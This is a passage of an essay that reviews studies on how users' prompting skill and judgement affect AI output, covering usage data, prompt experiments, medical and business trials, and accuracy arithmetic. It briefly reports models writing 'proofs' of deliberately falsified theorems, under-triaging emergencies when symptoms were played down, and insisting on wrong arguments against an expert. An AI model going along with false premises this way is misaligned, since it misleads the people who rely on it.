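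The researchers concluded that "how humans prompt is how Claude responds", and that Claude tends to give sophisticated answers only to sophisticated prompts. They also suggested that the way people prompt determines how effective the system can be. These claims go well beyond what the correlation supports.

For one thing, it is a correlation between averages of places, and the mix of topics alone can produce one. In the same data, requests about software averaged 13.8 years of schooling for the prompts and 13.8 for the replies, while requests for help with everyday personal life averaged 9.1 and 9.4. Imagine two countries whose people ask about nothing else and write about each topic in exactly the same way:

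| | Software | Personal life | Average prompt | Average reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80% | 20% | 12.9 years | 12.9 years |
| Country B | 20% | 80% | 10.0 years | 10.3 years |

Prompts and replies are both more advanced in Country A, but nobody in either country got a better answer by writing a better question. A user in Country B who copied Country A's style might gain nothing. Real countries surely differ in more than the topics their users ask about, but the averages can't separate the effect of topic from the effect of how questions are written.

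Claude also rated both sides of each conversation. If it overestimates the schooling a reader needs for anything about chemistry, it will overestimate both the question and the answer, which raises the correlation. Appel and colleagues checked the ratings against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts, and found that the estimates for prompts rise with the actual education of workers in each occupation, but they claim only that the measures are directionally correct.

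The larger problem is that reading level doesn't measure quality. The man who asked about ibuprofen would be worse off with an answer that only a pharmacist could follow. A simple reply serves someone who writes simply well if it is true. The correlation would be just as high if every answer in the sample were false.

The same data include a rough measure of quality, Claude's own judgement of whether it had completed the task. Success was lower in countries with more advanced prompts. It was higher in US states with more advanced prompts, but this relationship disappeared once the researchers allowed for income, type of use and other differences. When requests were grouped by task, Anthropic reports success on 66% of those at college level and 70% of those below high-school level. The likely explanation is that people who write advanced prompts bring harder problems, so these figures don't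 show whether better questions improve the output. Testing that requires giving the same system different questions for the same task.

### Changing the words while the task stays the same

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) report such an experiment, run in December 2023. Each of 1,893 people saw a target picture and had at least ten attempts to reproduce it by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly gave some people DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI model, and others its successor, DALL-E 3, without telling them which they had. They scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and using a program to measure how close each one came to the target, so the score didn't depend on anyone's taste. To motivate participants, they paid the best fifth $12 instead of $4.

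People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target. But they had also written different prompts, having seen what the better model could do. The researchers therefore ran the prompts from the DALL-E 2 group through DALL-E 3, which let them split the gain in two:

total gain = (new model with old prompts − old model with old prompts) + (new model with new prompts − new model with old prompts)

The first bracket is the effect of the model, which made up 51% of the gain. The second is the effect of the changed prompts, which made up the other 49%. For example, if the old model had averaged 60 points and the new one 70, the old prompts would have scored about 65 on the new model.

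The first half counts against the strict form of the ceiling claim, because the same words produced a better picture when the model improved. A ceiling set by the question would not have moved. The second half strongly supports the input claim, because people who kept writing for the old model would have missed about half of what the new one offered.

A third group used DALL-E 3 with its normal setting, in which GPT-4 silently rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it, usually by adding detail. This erased 58% of the improvement. On the imaginary scale, the score would drop from 70 to about 64. This probably happened because GPT-4 received the user's prompt but not the target picture, so any detail it added was a guess. For example, if the target shows a barn at noon and the user writes "a red barn in a field", adding a sunset to the prompt would make the image less like the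 target.

This task makes the prompt unusually important. The user could see the right answer and had to describe it to a model that couldn't, so the model could reproduce anything she left out only by luck. Someone who asks why her car won't start is in nearly the opposite position, since she doesn't know the answer and hopes the system can provide it. The 49% figure also comes from two image models that are now old. For both reasons, applying it to questions in general would be a mistake.

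Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple formula for how model and user combine:

quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Let θ be the model's capacity and s the user's skill at prompting, and let 1 be perfect quality. If the user adds effort until the gain in quality per extra unit of effort falls to k, she reaches a quality of 1 − k/(θs). Suppose k is 0.1, and compare a user of skill 0.5 with one of skill 1. On a model of capacity 0.4, they reach 0.50 and 0.75. On a model of capacity 0.8, they reach 0.75 and 0.875, so the gap halves and the less skilled user does as well as the more skilled one did on the weaker model. This is a prediction from the formula the researchers chose, not a finding, but it implies that the question partly limits the answer, and limits it less as models improve.

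Exam questions isolate the effect of wording better, because each one already contains everything needed to answer it. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues used them in the *Prompting Science Reports*, a series that began in 2025. They asked models the same difficult multiple-choice science questions many times, changing only the phrasing around them. In the first report, saying "please" helped on some questions and hurt on others, with little effect on the average. Later reports found no general benefit from offering the model a tip or threatening it. Asking a model to think step by step, once standard advice, did little for newer models that already reason at length before they answer.

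The series also tested personas, instructions such as "you are a world-class physicist". These generally did not make factual answers more accurate, whereas telling a model to be a layman or a small child often made them less accurate. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), Hu, Rostami and Thomason found that their personas helped with style and tone but lowered scores on a test of factual knowledge by a few percentage points. This fits the mechanism fairly well, since a persona changes what sort of text the model produces but doesn't add to its knowledge.

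Prompts mattered much more in the picture experiment than in these results, I think because the changes to the prompts there added information. "The barn is on the left" gave the system a fact about the target that it had no other way to learn, while "please" and "you are an expert" carry no information about a physics problem. Tricks of wording may well keep losing value as models improve, but a better model will still need the facts that only the user can supply.

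### Repairing a poor question

Some poor questions contain enough for a system to work out what the user needs. A woman types "excel total says 0 but there are numbers there, is the sum formula broken". Her diagnosis is wrong, and she has left out nearly everything a technician would ask for. But a common cause of this problem is that the numbers are stored as text, which the SUM function skips when it adds up a range. A model trained on thousands of similar complaints can give her this explanation, steps for converting the cells, and a less likely cause in case the total doesn't change. She didn't know that numbers could be stored as text, so she couldn't have asked about it. The answer is better than her question, and she can check it in a few seconds.

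In other cases no amount of inference will do. An airline cancels a woman's flight and offers her either a £300 refund or a £350 voucher that expires in a year. She asks which to take. The answer depends on whether she will fly with that airline again within the year, and she hasn't said. Suppose that 60% of passengers will, and that each of them knows it. For a passenger about whom the system knows nothing else, the voucher is worth

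0.6 × £350 = £210

so the best single answer is to take the refund, which gives everyone £300. If the system asks one question first, it can send the frequent flyers to the voucher and the rest to the refund:

0.6 × £350 + 0.4 × £300 = £330

Asking the question is worth £30 per passenger on average. A more intelligent system that did not ask, and had only her words to work from, still could not improve on £300. Her words don't contain the fact, and by the data-processing inequality, processing them can't add it. The system might find the fact elsewhere, such as in her calendar if she has given it access, so what "only the user knows" depends partly on what the system can look up.

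Instead of asking for a missing fact, a system can also answer for both cases, for example by recommending the voucher if the user is sure to use it and the refund otherwise. This works as well as a question when only one fact is missing. But five independent yes-or-no facts produce 32 cases, and five questions are much easier to read than 32 answers.

Knowing what to ask is a separate skill from solving the problem. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models problems that were each missing exactly one necessary fact, and had them choose the question that would supply it. The best models of the time did well on school arithmetic but chose correctly only about 40 to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often chose wrongly even when they could solve the complete version of the problem.

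Supplying the facts later does not always help either. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn to each of 15 models. Performance fell by 39% on average across six kinds of task. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did nearly as well as on the original instructions, so splitting them had lost little information. The models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep those assumptions after the user had contradicted them. The obstacle was the system, since the user had provided everything that mattered by the end. A practical remedy is to start again with all the facts in one message.

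The evidence from ordinary use is more hopeful. Appel and colleagues estimated a success rate of 67% for conversations on Claude's website, where users can clarify and correct, and 49% for single exchanges with businesses' software, even though the website tasks were longer. They suggest that the back-and-forth may explain the difference. However, the two groups brought different tasks, and Claude judged its own success in both. Laban and colleagues ran the controlled comparison, though on models that have since been replaced.

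False assumptions in a question are harder for a system to handle than gaps, because a good answer has to contradict the person who asked. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered recent competition theorems to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but it still produced a "proof" of the false statement 29% of the time. A model that could do the mathematics had all the information it needed to object, but it was asked for a proof, and in written text a request for a proof is usually followed by one.

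A system that objects too readily has the opposite problem. In July 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when one can undo a polynomial map. Cook (2026) describes in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* how, two days later, he asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the discovery. Claude, whose training data predated the discovery, replied that his premise was not quite right because nobody had found a counterexample. It still answered the useful part of the question by saying that opinion had been divided.

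The blogger minimaxir (2026) noticed the odd position models were in. They could check the counterexample with a routine calculation, but everything in their training suggested that the problem was open and that a stranger in a chat was unlikely to have solved it. One person watched Claude verify the result in seven ways. In another chat, Claude searched the web and found that it had produced the counterexample itself. In these cases the user's question was sound and the model could get the fact it lacked by calculating or looking it up, whereas the woman's travel plans could not be checked in either way.

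### What Tao's questions added

There is also a public record of an expert working to understand the counterexample. Anyone could verify the counterexample with a short calculation, but in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) thought that its raw form looked like "a massive miracle", because more than a thousand terms that might have appeared in the calculation all cancelled out. He wanted an explanation with as few miracles as possible, and he published the long conversation with ChatGPT in which he discussed the problem and confirmed several of his calculations.

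In *Brute intelligence*, Benn quotes two of Tao's questions. In one, Tao points out that rescaling the map's inputs in a certain way rescales its outputs in a matching way. He suggests that this reduces the three-dimensional problem to a kind of twisted two-dimensional one, and asks whether there is a general theory of such things. In the other, he says he can see why a certain expression is simple in five dimensions, but not why it stays simple after the reduction to three, where he would have expected a familiar correction from linear algebra.

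An outsider could have typed "explain why this works" and received a competent explanation. Unlike the outsider, Tao offers a possible explanation for the system to test and says what he expected, so the reply can address the exact point where his expectation failed. A persona or polite phrase could not replace this information about the problem and his own understanding of it.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs reward expertise*, notes that Tao also keeps his messages short and almost never follows the model's suggestions about where to go next. When a reply looks wrong, Tao seldom contradicts it outright, but says something like "this looks more complex than I was hoping for". He gets much terser replies than Goedecke does on mathematics, which Goedecke attributes to the model recognising an expert. Goedecke concludes that for many tasks the person is the bottleneck,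 because the information is already in the model and it takes a very smart human to get it out.

This is plausible, but one conversation can't establish it. Nobody put a weaker mathematician's questions to the same model with the same goal. Tao also switched to a paid version partway through, according to Benn, so the change of model may explain some of the difference in the replies. And expert objections don't always work. The set theorist Asaf Karagila describes arguing with ChatGPT about a proof in his own field. He cited the relevant definitions and theorems, but its replies only became more insistent. He ran out of tokens before it convinced him or produced a correct argument.

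Cruder questions have sometimes been enough. In the same week as Tao's conversation, the mathematician Dmitry Rybin announced that ChatGPT had disproved another conjecture, about the cost of routing flows through a network. Rybin sent just four messages, according to Zucker's *You Should Do a Breakthrough*. The first named the conjecture, asked for a counterexample and told the model it should "do a breakthrough". The others mostly told it to keep going. Similarly, Scientific American reports that the decisive instruction behind OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture told the model not to give up.

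Rybin's request was crudely worded, but it named a precise mathematical statement, which determines what would count as a counterexample. He also had to know that the conjecture existed and was worth attacking. The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. That seems too strong as a general rule, since the woman with the spreadsheet got what she needed without understanding her problem. It is more convincing for research, where the same problem has not already come up many times.

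Tao could not have specified the explanation he wanted in one message. Whether an explanation stops a result from seeming miraculous depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what the reader already finds natural. Each time he said that a reply was more complicated than he had hoped, he told the system more about what he wanted. He could not have stated most of this until he had seen an answer that fell short.

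## Do more skilled users get better results from the same system?

Tao is among the best mathematicians alive, so his success with ChatGPT is a poor guide to how a small difference in knowledge between two accountants would affect their results. Studying such differences requires many users and a common measure of success. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is a version of Claude that reads a user's files, writes programs and runs them.

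"Expertise" here means knowledge of the task at hand, whatever the user's job. A senior engineer asking her first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at that task. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert if he tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the month-end case it gets wrong. A Claude model rated the user in each transcript on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round.

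The model also classified each session by whether it succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the user achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. A looser measure counted every session that at least partly succeeded.

| User's expertise | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

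These rates compare sessions on the same kind of work and subject, in the same month and with a similar estimated value, so experts don't look better just because they bring easier tasks. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. The gap looks smaller on the looser measure, but 23% of novice sessions still failed, compared with 8 or 9% in the other groups.

The figures support the input claim. They are also evidence against the strict ceiling, since novices got at least part of what they wanted in more than three quarters of their sessions. Anthropic did not measure what these novices could have done without Claude, but someone who gives generic instructions and shows no knowledge of the subject would probably not have got far alone.

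The main weakness is that the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. If Claude misreads a clear request and works on the wrong file, the user may reply with short, irritable messages. He then looks less expert and the session has failed, although his knowledge had nothing to do with the failure. Experts may also leave more evidence of success in the transcript. People who know what a test suite is will ask for one, while a novice whose budget sheet finally adds up may close the window without saying that it worked.

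Raw comparisons between novices and experts can exaggerate a great deal. A typical message from an expert set off 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words of output, against 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. Once Anthropic allowed for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale added only 9% to the actions and 13% to the output. There are four steps from novice to expert:

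1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41 and 1.13⁴ ≈ 1.63

Expertise itself is associated with about 1.4 times as many actions, compared with 2.4 times in the raw figures, and with 1.6 times as much output, compared with more than 5 times in the raw figures.

Expertise seems to matter most when something goes wrong. In sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without a line of code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. The experts' troubled sessions tended to involve more valuable work, so their problems were probably not easier.

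### Do people improve with practice?

A user can know her subject well and still be new to AI. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) looked for the effect of practice in conversations from one week in February 2026. Conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier than for newer users. Claude again judged which conversations succeeded.

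Some of this difference came from the choice of tasks, since longstanding users use the system more for work and less for sports scores or haiku. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and it was about 4 with further controls for country, model and type of use.

It is tempting to conclude that practice is worth 4 points, but the same figure could appear if nobody learned anything. Imagine 100 people who join on the same day. Fifty of them succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other fifty in 75%, and none of them ever improves. The average for newcomers is 67.5%. Over six months most of the less successful people lose interest, so that 15 of them remain, along with 45 of the others. The average among those who stayed is

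(15 × 60% + 45 × 75%) ÷ 60 = 71.25%

which is nearly 4 points higher. Anthropic raises this problem itself, as well as the possibility that early adopters were different people from the start. Controls for task and country can't remove either one. A study would have to follow the same people from their first day, including those who quit.

Practice might also teach people to check the system's output. In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January and had Claude note which of 11 helpful habits each user showed. About an eighth of the conversations produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely than users in the others to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to give examples. But they were 5.2 points less likely to notice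 missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

One explanation is that a polished document looks finished, so people stop checking it. But a user may test a new spreadsheet outside the chat, where the transcript doesn't record it, and someone designing a party invitation has few facts to check. Anthropic mentions both possibilities. The figures do show that, at least within the chat, a user can give careful instructions without carefully checking the results, or the reverse.

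### A diagnosis lost twice

These records don't show how people would have done without Claude, or how Claude would have done the same tasks without them. A trial can test both. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions a person in each scenario should consider.

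The participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

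Given the full scenario, the models alone identified at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group, who didn't use the models, had 1.76 times the odds of identifying a relevant condition. If a third of the people using the models succeeded, nearly half of the control group did. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

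Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, so it is possible to see where the diagnosis went missing:

- Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases.
- In conversation with users, they mentioned one in 66 to 73% of cases, depending on the model.
- In their final answers, users named one in less than 34.5%.

Roughly 26 points disappeared before a good suggestion reached the user, and another 34 or so afterwards.

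Much of the first loss came from what people left out. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

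The second loss occurred because users often didn't adopt the models' correct suggestions. This is understandable, since patients who could reliably pick the right condition from a list would have had little need for the list. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

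This result is bad for the users, but it does not support the strict claim that a system's output cannot be better than its user's questions and judgement. The conversations contained a relevant condition about two thirds of the time, well above the rate at which the control group identified one without a chatbot, so the output was better than these users' unaided judgement even though they failed to benefit from it.

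The trial ran from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it unclear whether users will do better with them. They also tried replacing the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and how well they did on a particular scenario did not predict how well real people did on it. This is a reason to be cautious about any test with simulated users, including the one in which Laban and colleagues gave models instructions piece by piece.

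*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a service for medical questions. In more than half of the true emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended being seen within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department. Its advice on borderline cases also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the description included a relative or friend who played the symptoms down. So a user's framing can still mislead a more recent system.

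The same article argues that chatbots should ask about what patients have not thought to mention, as doctors do when they take a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. This suggests that patients can supply most of what a doctor needs if they are asked the right questions.

### Doctors with GPT-4

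The participants may have done badly because they were not doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 experiment in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. A random half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

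The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is quite possible but a large one is not. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

That last figure probably overstates how much better GPT-4 was than the doctors at diagnosis itself. It comes from only three runs of GPT-4, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. Clinicians had already examined the patients and selected the facts for each case, which is a large part of a diagnosis. The scoring also rewarded writing down evidence on both sides, and a hurried doctor may leave out things she knows.

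Goh and colleagues also divided the doctors by experience. Those who already used models like GPT-4 more than once a month scored about 5 points higher with it than without it, and the rest gained nothing. This is only weak evidence that practice helps, because the group with GPT-4 contained just nine regular users and the confidence interval for their gain ran from −7 to 16. The comparison by seniority is no clearer, with senior doctors gaining half a point and doctors still in training gaining 3.

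The doctors did not simply adopt the better answers, possibly because they wrote poor prompts, clung to a first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

In a later trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors worked through five cases about how to manage a patient, again with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The extra time may account for part of the gain. According to the review, the better result than in the earlier trial could also come from differences in the tasks, the information or the scoring. Still, the later trial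 shows that doctors can benefit from a model of GPT-4's generation, which is now old.

### The arithmetic of overruling

A competent person with a good model can do worse than the model alone, even if she checks every answer in good faith. Suppose the model is right with probability p. The user changes a right answer to a wrong one at a rate o, and a wrong answer to a right one at a rate c. Their accuracy together is

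p(1 − o) + (1 − p)c

Take a model that is right 90% of the time, and a user who spoils 20% of its right answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75

Her checking has cost 15 points. She repairs a larger share of the wrong answers than she spoils of the right ones, but there are nine times as many right answers to spoil. For her to help, (1 − p)c must be greater than po, or

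c ÷ o > p ÷ (1 − p)

With p at 0.9, her repair rate must be more than nine times her spoiling rate. She can't reach that, because even if she repaired every error, the total would be 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82, which is below 0.9.

A user's checking can also start to lower accuracy as the model improves, even if she gets no worse at it. Suppose she corrects 30% of the model's wrong answers (c) and spoils 5% of its right ones (o). Her checking would raise accuracy from 60% to 69% with a weaker model, but lower it from 90% to 88.5% with a stronger one. It stops helping once the model's own accuracy reaches c ÷ (c + o), or about 86% in this example. In practice her rates would change too, because she might overrule a better model less often and its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

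*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two tasks from a single set of experiments. In both, participants saw an AI's verdict before making their own decision. The AI was equally accurate on the two tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

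The AI got 73 of 100 hotel reviews right, but people using it got 69, so they must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected mistakes. For example, they could have corrected 6 of its 27 mistakes and changed 10 of its right answers to wrong ones. On the bird task, where the AI also made 27 mistakes per 100, people using it got 90 right. They must have corrected at least 17 of those mistakes, and more if they changed any right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The figures fit this explanation, though the experiments did not test it directly.

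The two examples reflect a wider pattern. The 2024 analysis pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with AI that chose between options rather than writing text. Where people were better than the AI, people working with AI beat people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Overall, the pair fell short of the better partner by 0.23, compared with the 0.35 that the same researchers later found with generative AI. Both figures are uncertain enough that the shortfall may not have grown, but there is no sign that it has gone away.

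In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after hearing from the AI, which is the arrangement the formula describes. A person could instead choose the subject and argument of a report, for instance, and leave the routine paragraphs to the machine. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues have since found that, in newer experiments with generative AI, results were better when people and AI divided the work. They think this needs further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may differ in other ways.

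The type of task also matters. In the 2024 analysis, pairs scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better partner alone when they chose between fixed options, and 0.19 above when they created something, such as a text or a picture. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effects. A user can improve one paragraph of a good draft and keep the rest, but reversing a correct yes-or-no answer makes it entirely wrong.

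The formula treats p as fixed, but when it is applied to advice, the user's question can change p. In Bean and colleagues' trial, p was about 0.95 when the system received the full scenario and about 0.69 when it received people's own descriptions. With p at 0.69 and a final accuracy of 34.5%, the formula implies that users lost about half of the good suggestions they received, or more if they sometimes thought of a relevant condition themselves.

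It also treats every mistake as equally serious. Suppose 100 people ask the 90%-accurate model about a headache, and together they spoil 20% of its right answers and repair 30% of its wrong ones. They spoil 18 answers and repair 3, so accuracy falls to 75%. If the 18 make needless trips to hospital, and the 3 are people with strokes whom the model had told to stay at home, most of us would accept the lower accuracy.

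### Who has to choose?

In some studies AI narrows the gap between the least skilled people and their colleagues by helping the least skilled most, but in others it widens the gap. The clearest example of widening is *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), which studied 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. A random half could message an assistant built on GPT-4 on WhatsApp as often as they liked, and the others received a business guide. The researchers then tracked revenues and profits for two months.

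On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had performed above the median beforehand gained about 15%, while the others lost about 8%. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version later published in *Management Science*, reports a loss of nearly 10%. The gain is less certain than the loss because profits varied so much among the stronger businesses.

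Otis and colleagues found no sign that the more successful owners did better by asking better questions. Both groups sent about the same number of messages, of similar length and on similar topics. The researchers trained a program to guess from the messages whether an owner belonged to the stronger or the weaker group, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The same test on the assistant's replies gave 48%. The sample may have been too small to detect a subtle difference in the questions, but a large one should have shown up.

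The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and weaker and stronger owners used them differently. Weaker owners with the assistant were about 12 percentage points more likely to report price cuts, discounts or advertising than those without it, whose rate was 39%. Stronger owners reported changes that suited their own business, such as using another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé.

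Generic advice of this kind can easily do harm. Suppose a baker sells 100 loaves a day at 60 shillings each, and each costs her 50 to make. She earns 1,000 shillings a day. If she cuts the price by 5%, to 57 shillings, she earns 7 shillings a loaf instead of 10 and has to sell 143 loaves to earn the same amount. Whether such a small cut would raise sales by 43% depends on her street and her competitors. She knows both, but the assistant has no information about them unless she provides it. The analysis of what owners implemented was exploratory, and stronger owners may also have had more cash to carry out the better ideas. Still, the study fits the uptake claim more closely than any other here, since the two groups got much the same output but very different results.

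Otis and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond on customer support, and by Noy and Zhang on business writing. In both experiments, the weakest performers gained the most. The Kenyan trial and both earlier experiments used models from before 2025, so a difference in model generation is unlikely to explain the opposite results.

A better explanation is how much the user had to choose and judge. The customer brings the problem to a support worker, and a suggested reply is often good enough to send. In a writing experiment, the researchers set the task, and a model's draft may already be a complete answer. Suppose one writer would earn 4 out of 10 for a press release and another would earn 6, while the model's draft would earn 7. If both hand in the draft, the weaker writer gains 3 points and the stronger gains 1, and neither has to be able to judge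 how good the draft is.

Now suppose the model offers business suggestions instead, half of which would raise profits by 10% and half of which would lower them by the same amount. An owner who picks a good one 80% of the time gains 6% on average:

0.8 × 10% − 0.2 × 10% = 6%

An owner who picks a good suggestion only 40% of the time loses 2%. The suggestions are identical, so the skill that matters here is choosing among them, which is different from the skill the model replaced in the press release.

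The researchers instructed the Kenyan assistant to answer with three to five pieces of advice, which left much of the choosing to the owners. An assistant that first asked about costs and competitors and then recommended a single change might have narrowed the gap. The trial didn't test this, but it suggests that the effect of a user's skill depends partly on how the system presents its answers.

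In Claude Code's records, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, and managers did slightly better than the software workers. So a lack of programming training made fairly little difference, because Claude could write the code. Claude could not supply task knowledge in the same way, such as an accountant's reconciliation rules. People who had that knowledge still got considerably more from Claude.

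## Can a model outperform the people whose work and labels it learns from?

Claude could write code for people who can't program because it had learned from programmers. One could therefore argue that the people a model learns from, rather than its user, limit how good its output can be. Pretraining adjusts a model to predict what people wrote, including their mistakes, so the best possible result seems to be a perfect copy of those people.

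A model learns from many people, who often make different mistakes. Those mistakes can cancel out, whereas a perfect copy of one person would repeat all of that person's mistakes.

### Mistakes that cancel out

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a labeller picks the right one 70% of the time. Three labellers answer separately and the majority decides. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

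0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

With five labellers, at least three must be right:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 83.7%

None of the five has become any better at the task. As long as each is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, adding labellers brings the majority as close to 100% as one likes. (If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three does worse than one alone, at 35.2%.)

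A model can learn the majority's answer even when each question has only one label. Suppose it trains on thousands of similar questions, each labelled by one labeller, and 30% of the labels are wrong because of random slips. Only the right labels follow a pattern, so the model's best prediction for a new question gives the right answer a probability of 70%. If it then always picks the more probable answer, it will be right every time.

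The calculation depends on the labellers making different mistakes. Suppose instead that on one question in five they all hold the same false belief, and that on the other four each is right 87.5% of the time. Each labeller is still right 70% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, but the majority gains much less:

| Labellers | Independent mistakes | One question in five wrong for all |
|---|---|---|
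| One | 70% | 70% |
| Majority of three | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| Majority of five | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| Majority of a very large number | nearly 100% | nearly 80% |

When labellers all vote the wrong way on a fifth of the questions, adding more labellers can't raise the accuracy of their majority vote above 80%. Until the 1980s, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but a bacterium turned out to cause most of them. Polling a thousand doctors in 1975 instead of ten would not have given a more accurate answer.

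### Learning chess from weak players

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model performing better than every person who produced its training data, and looks for it in chess. The researchers trained separate models on 2023 games from Lichess, a free chess website, by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500. (A new Lichess account starts at 1,500, so none of these players was strong.) Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers never gave it the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

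A model of this kind gives each possible move a probability, and a program then draws a move at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls the draw. The program in effect raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. When τ is 1 this changes nothing, and as τ approaches 0 nearly all the probability goes to the most likely move.

Suppose the data come from two players who meet the same position. Each finds the good move 40% of the time, but they have different favourite blunders:

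| | Blunder A | Good move | Blunder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Ben | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Model at temperature 0.2 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Model at temperature 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

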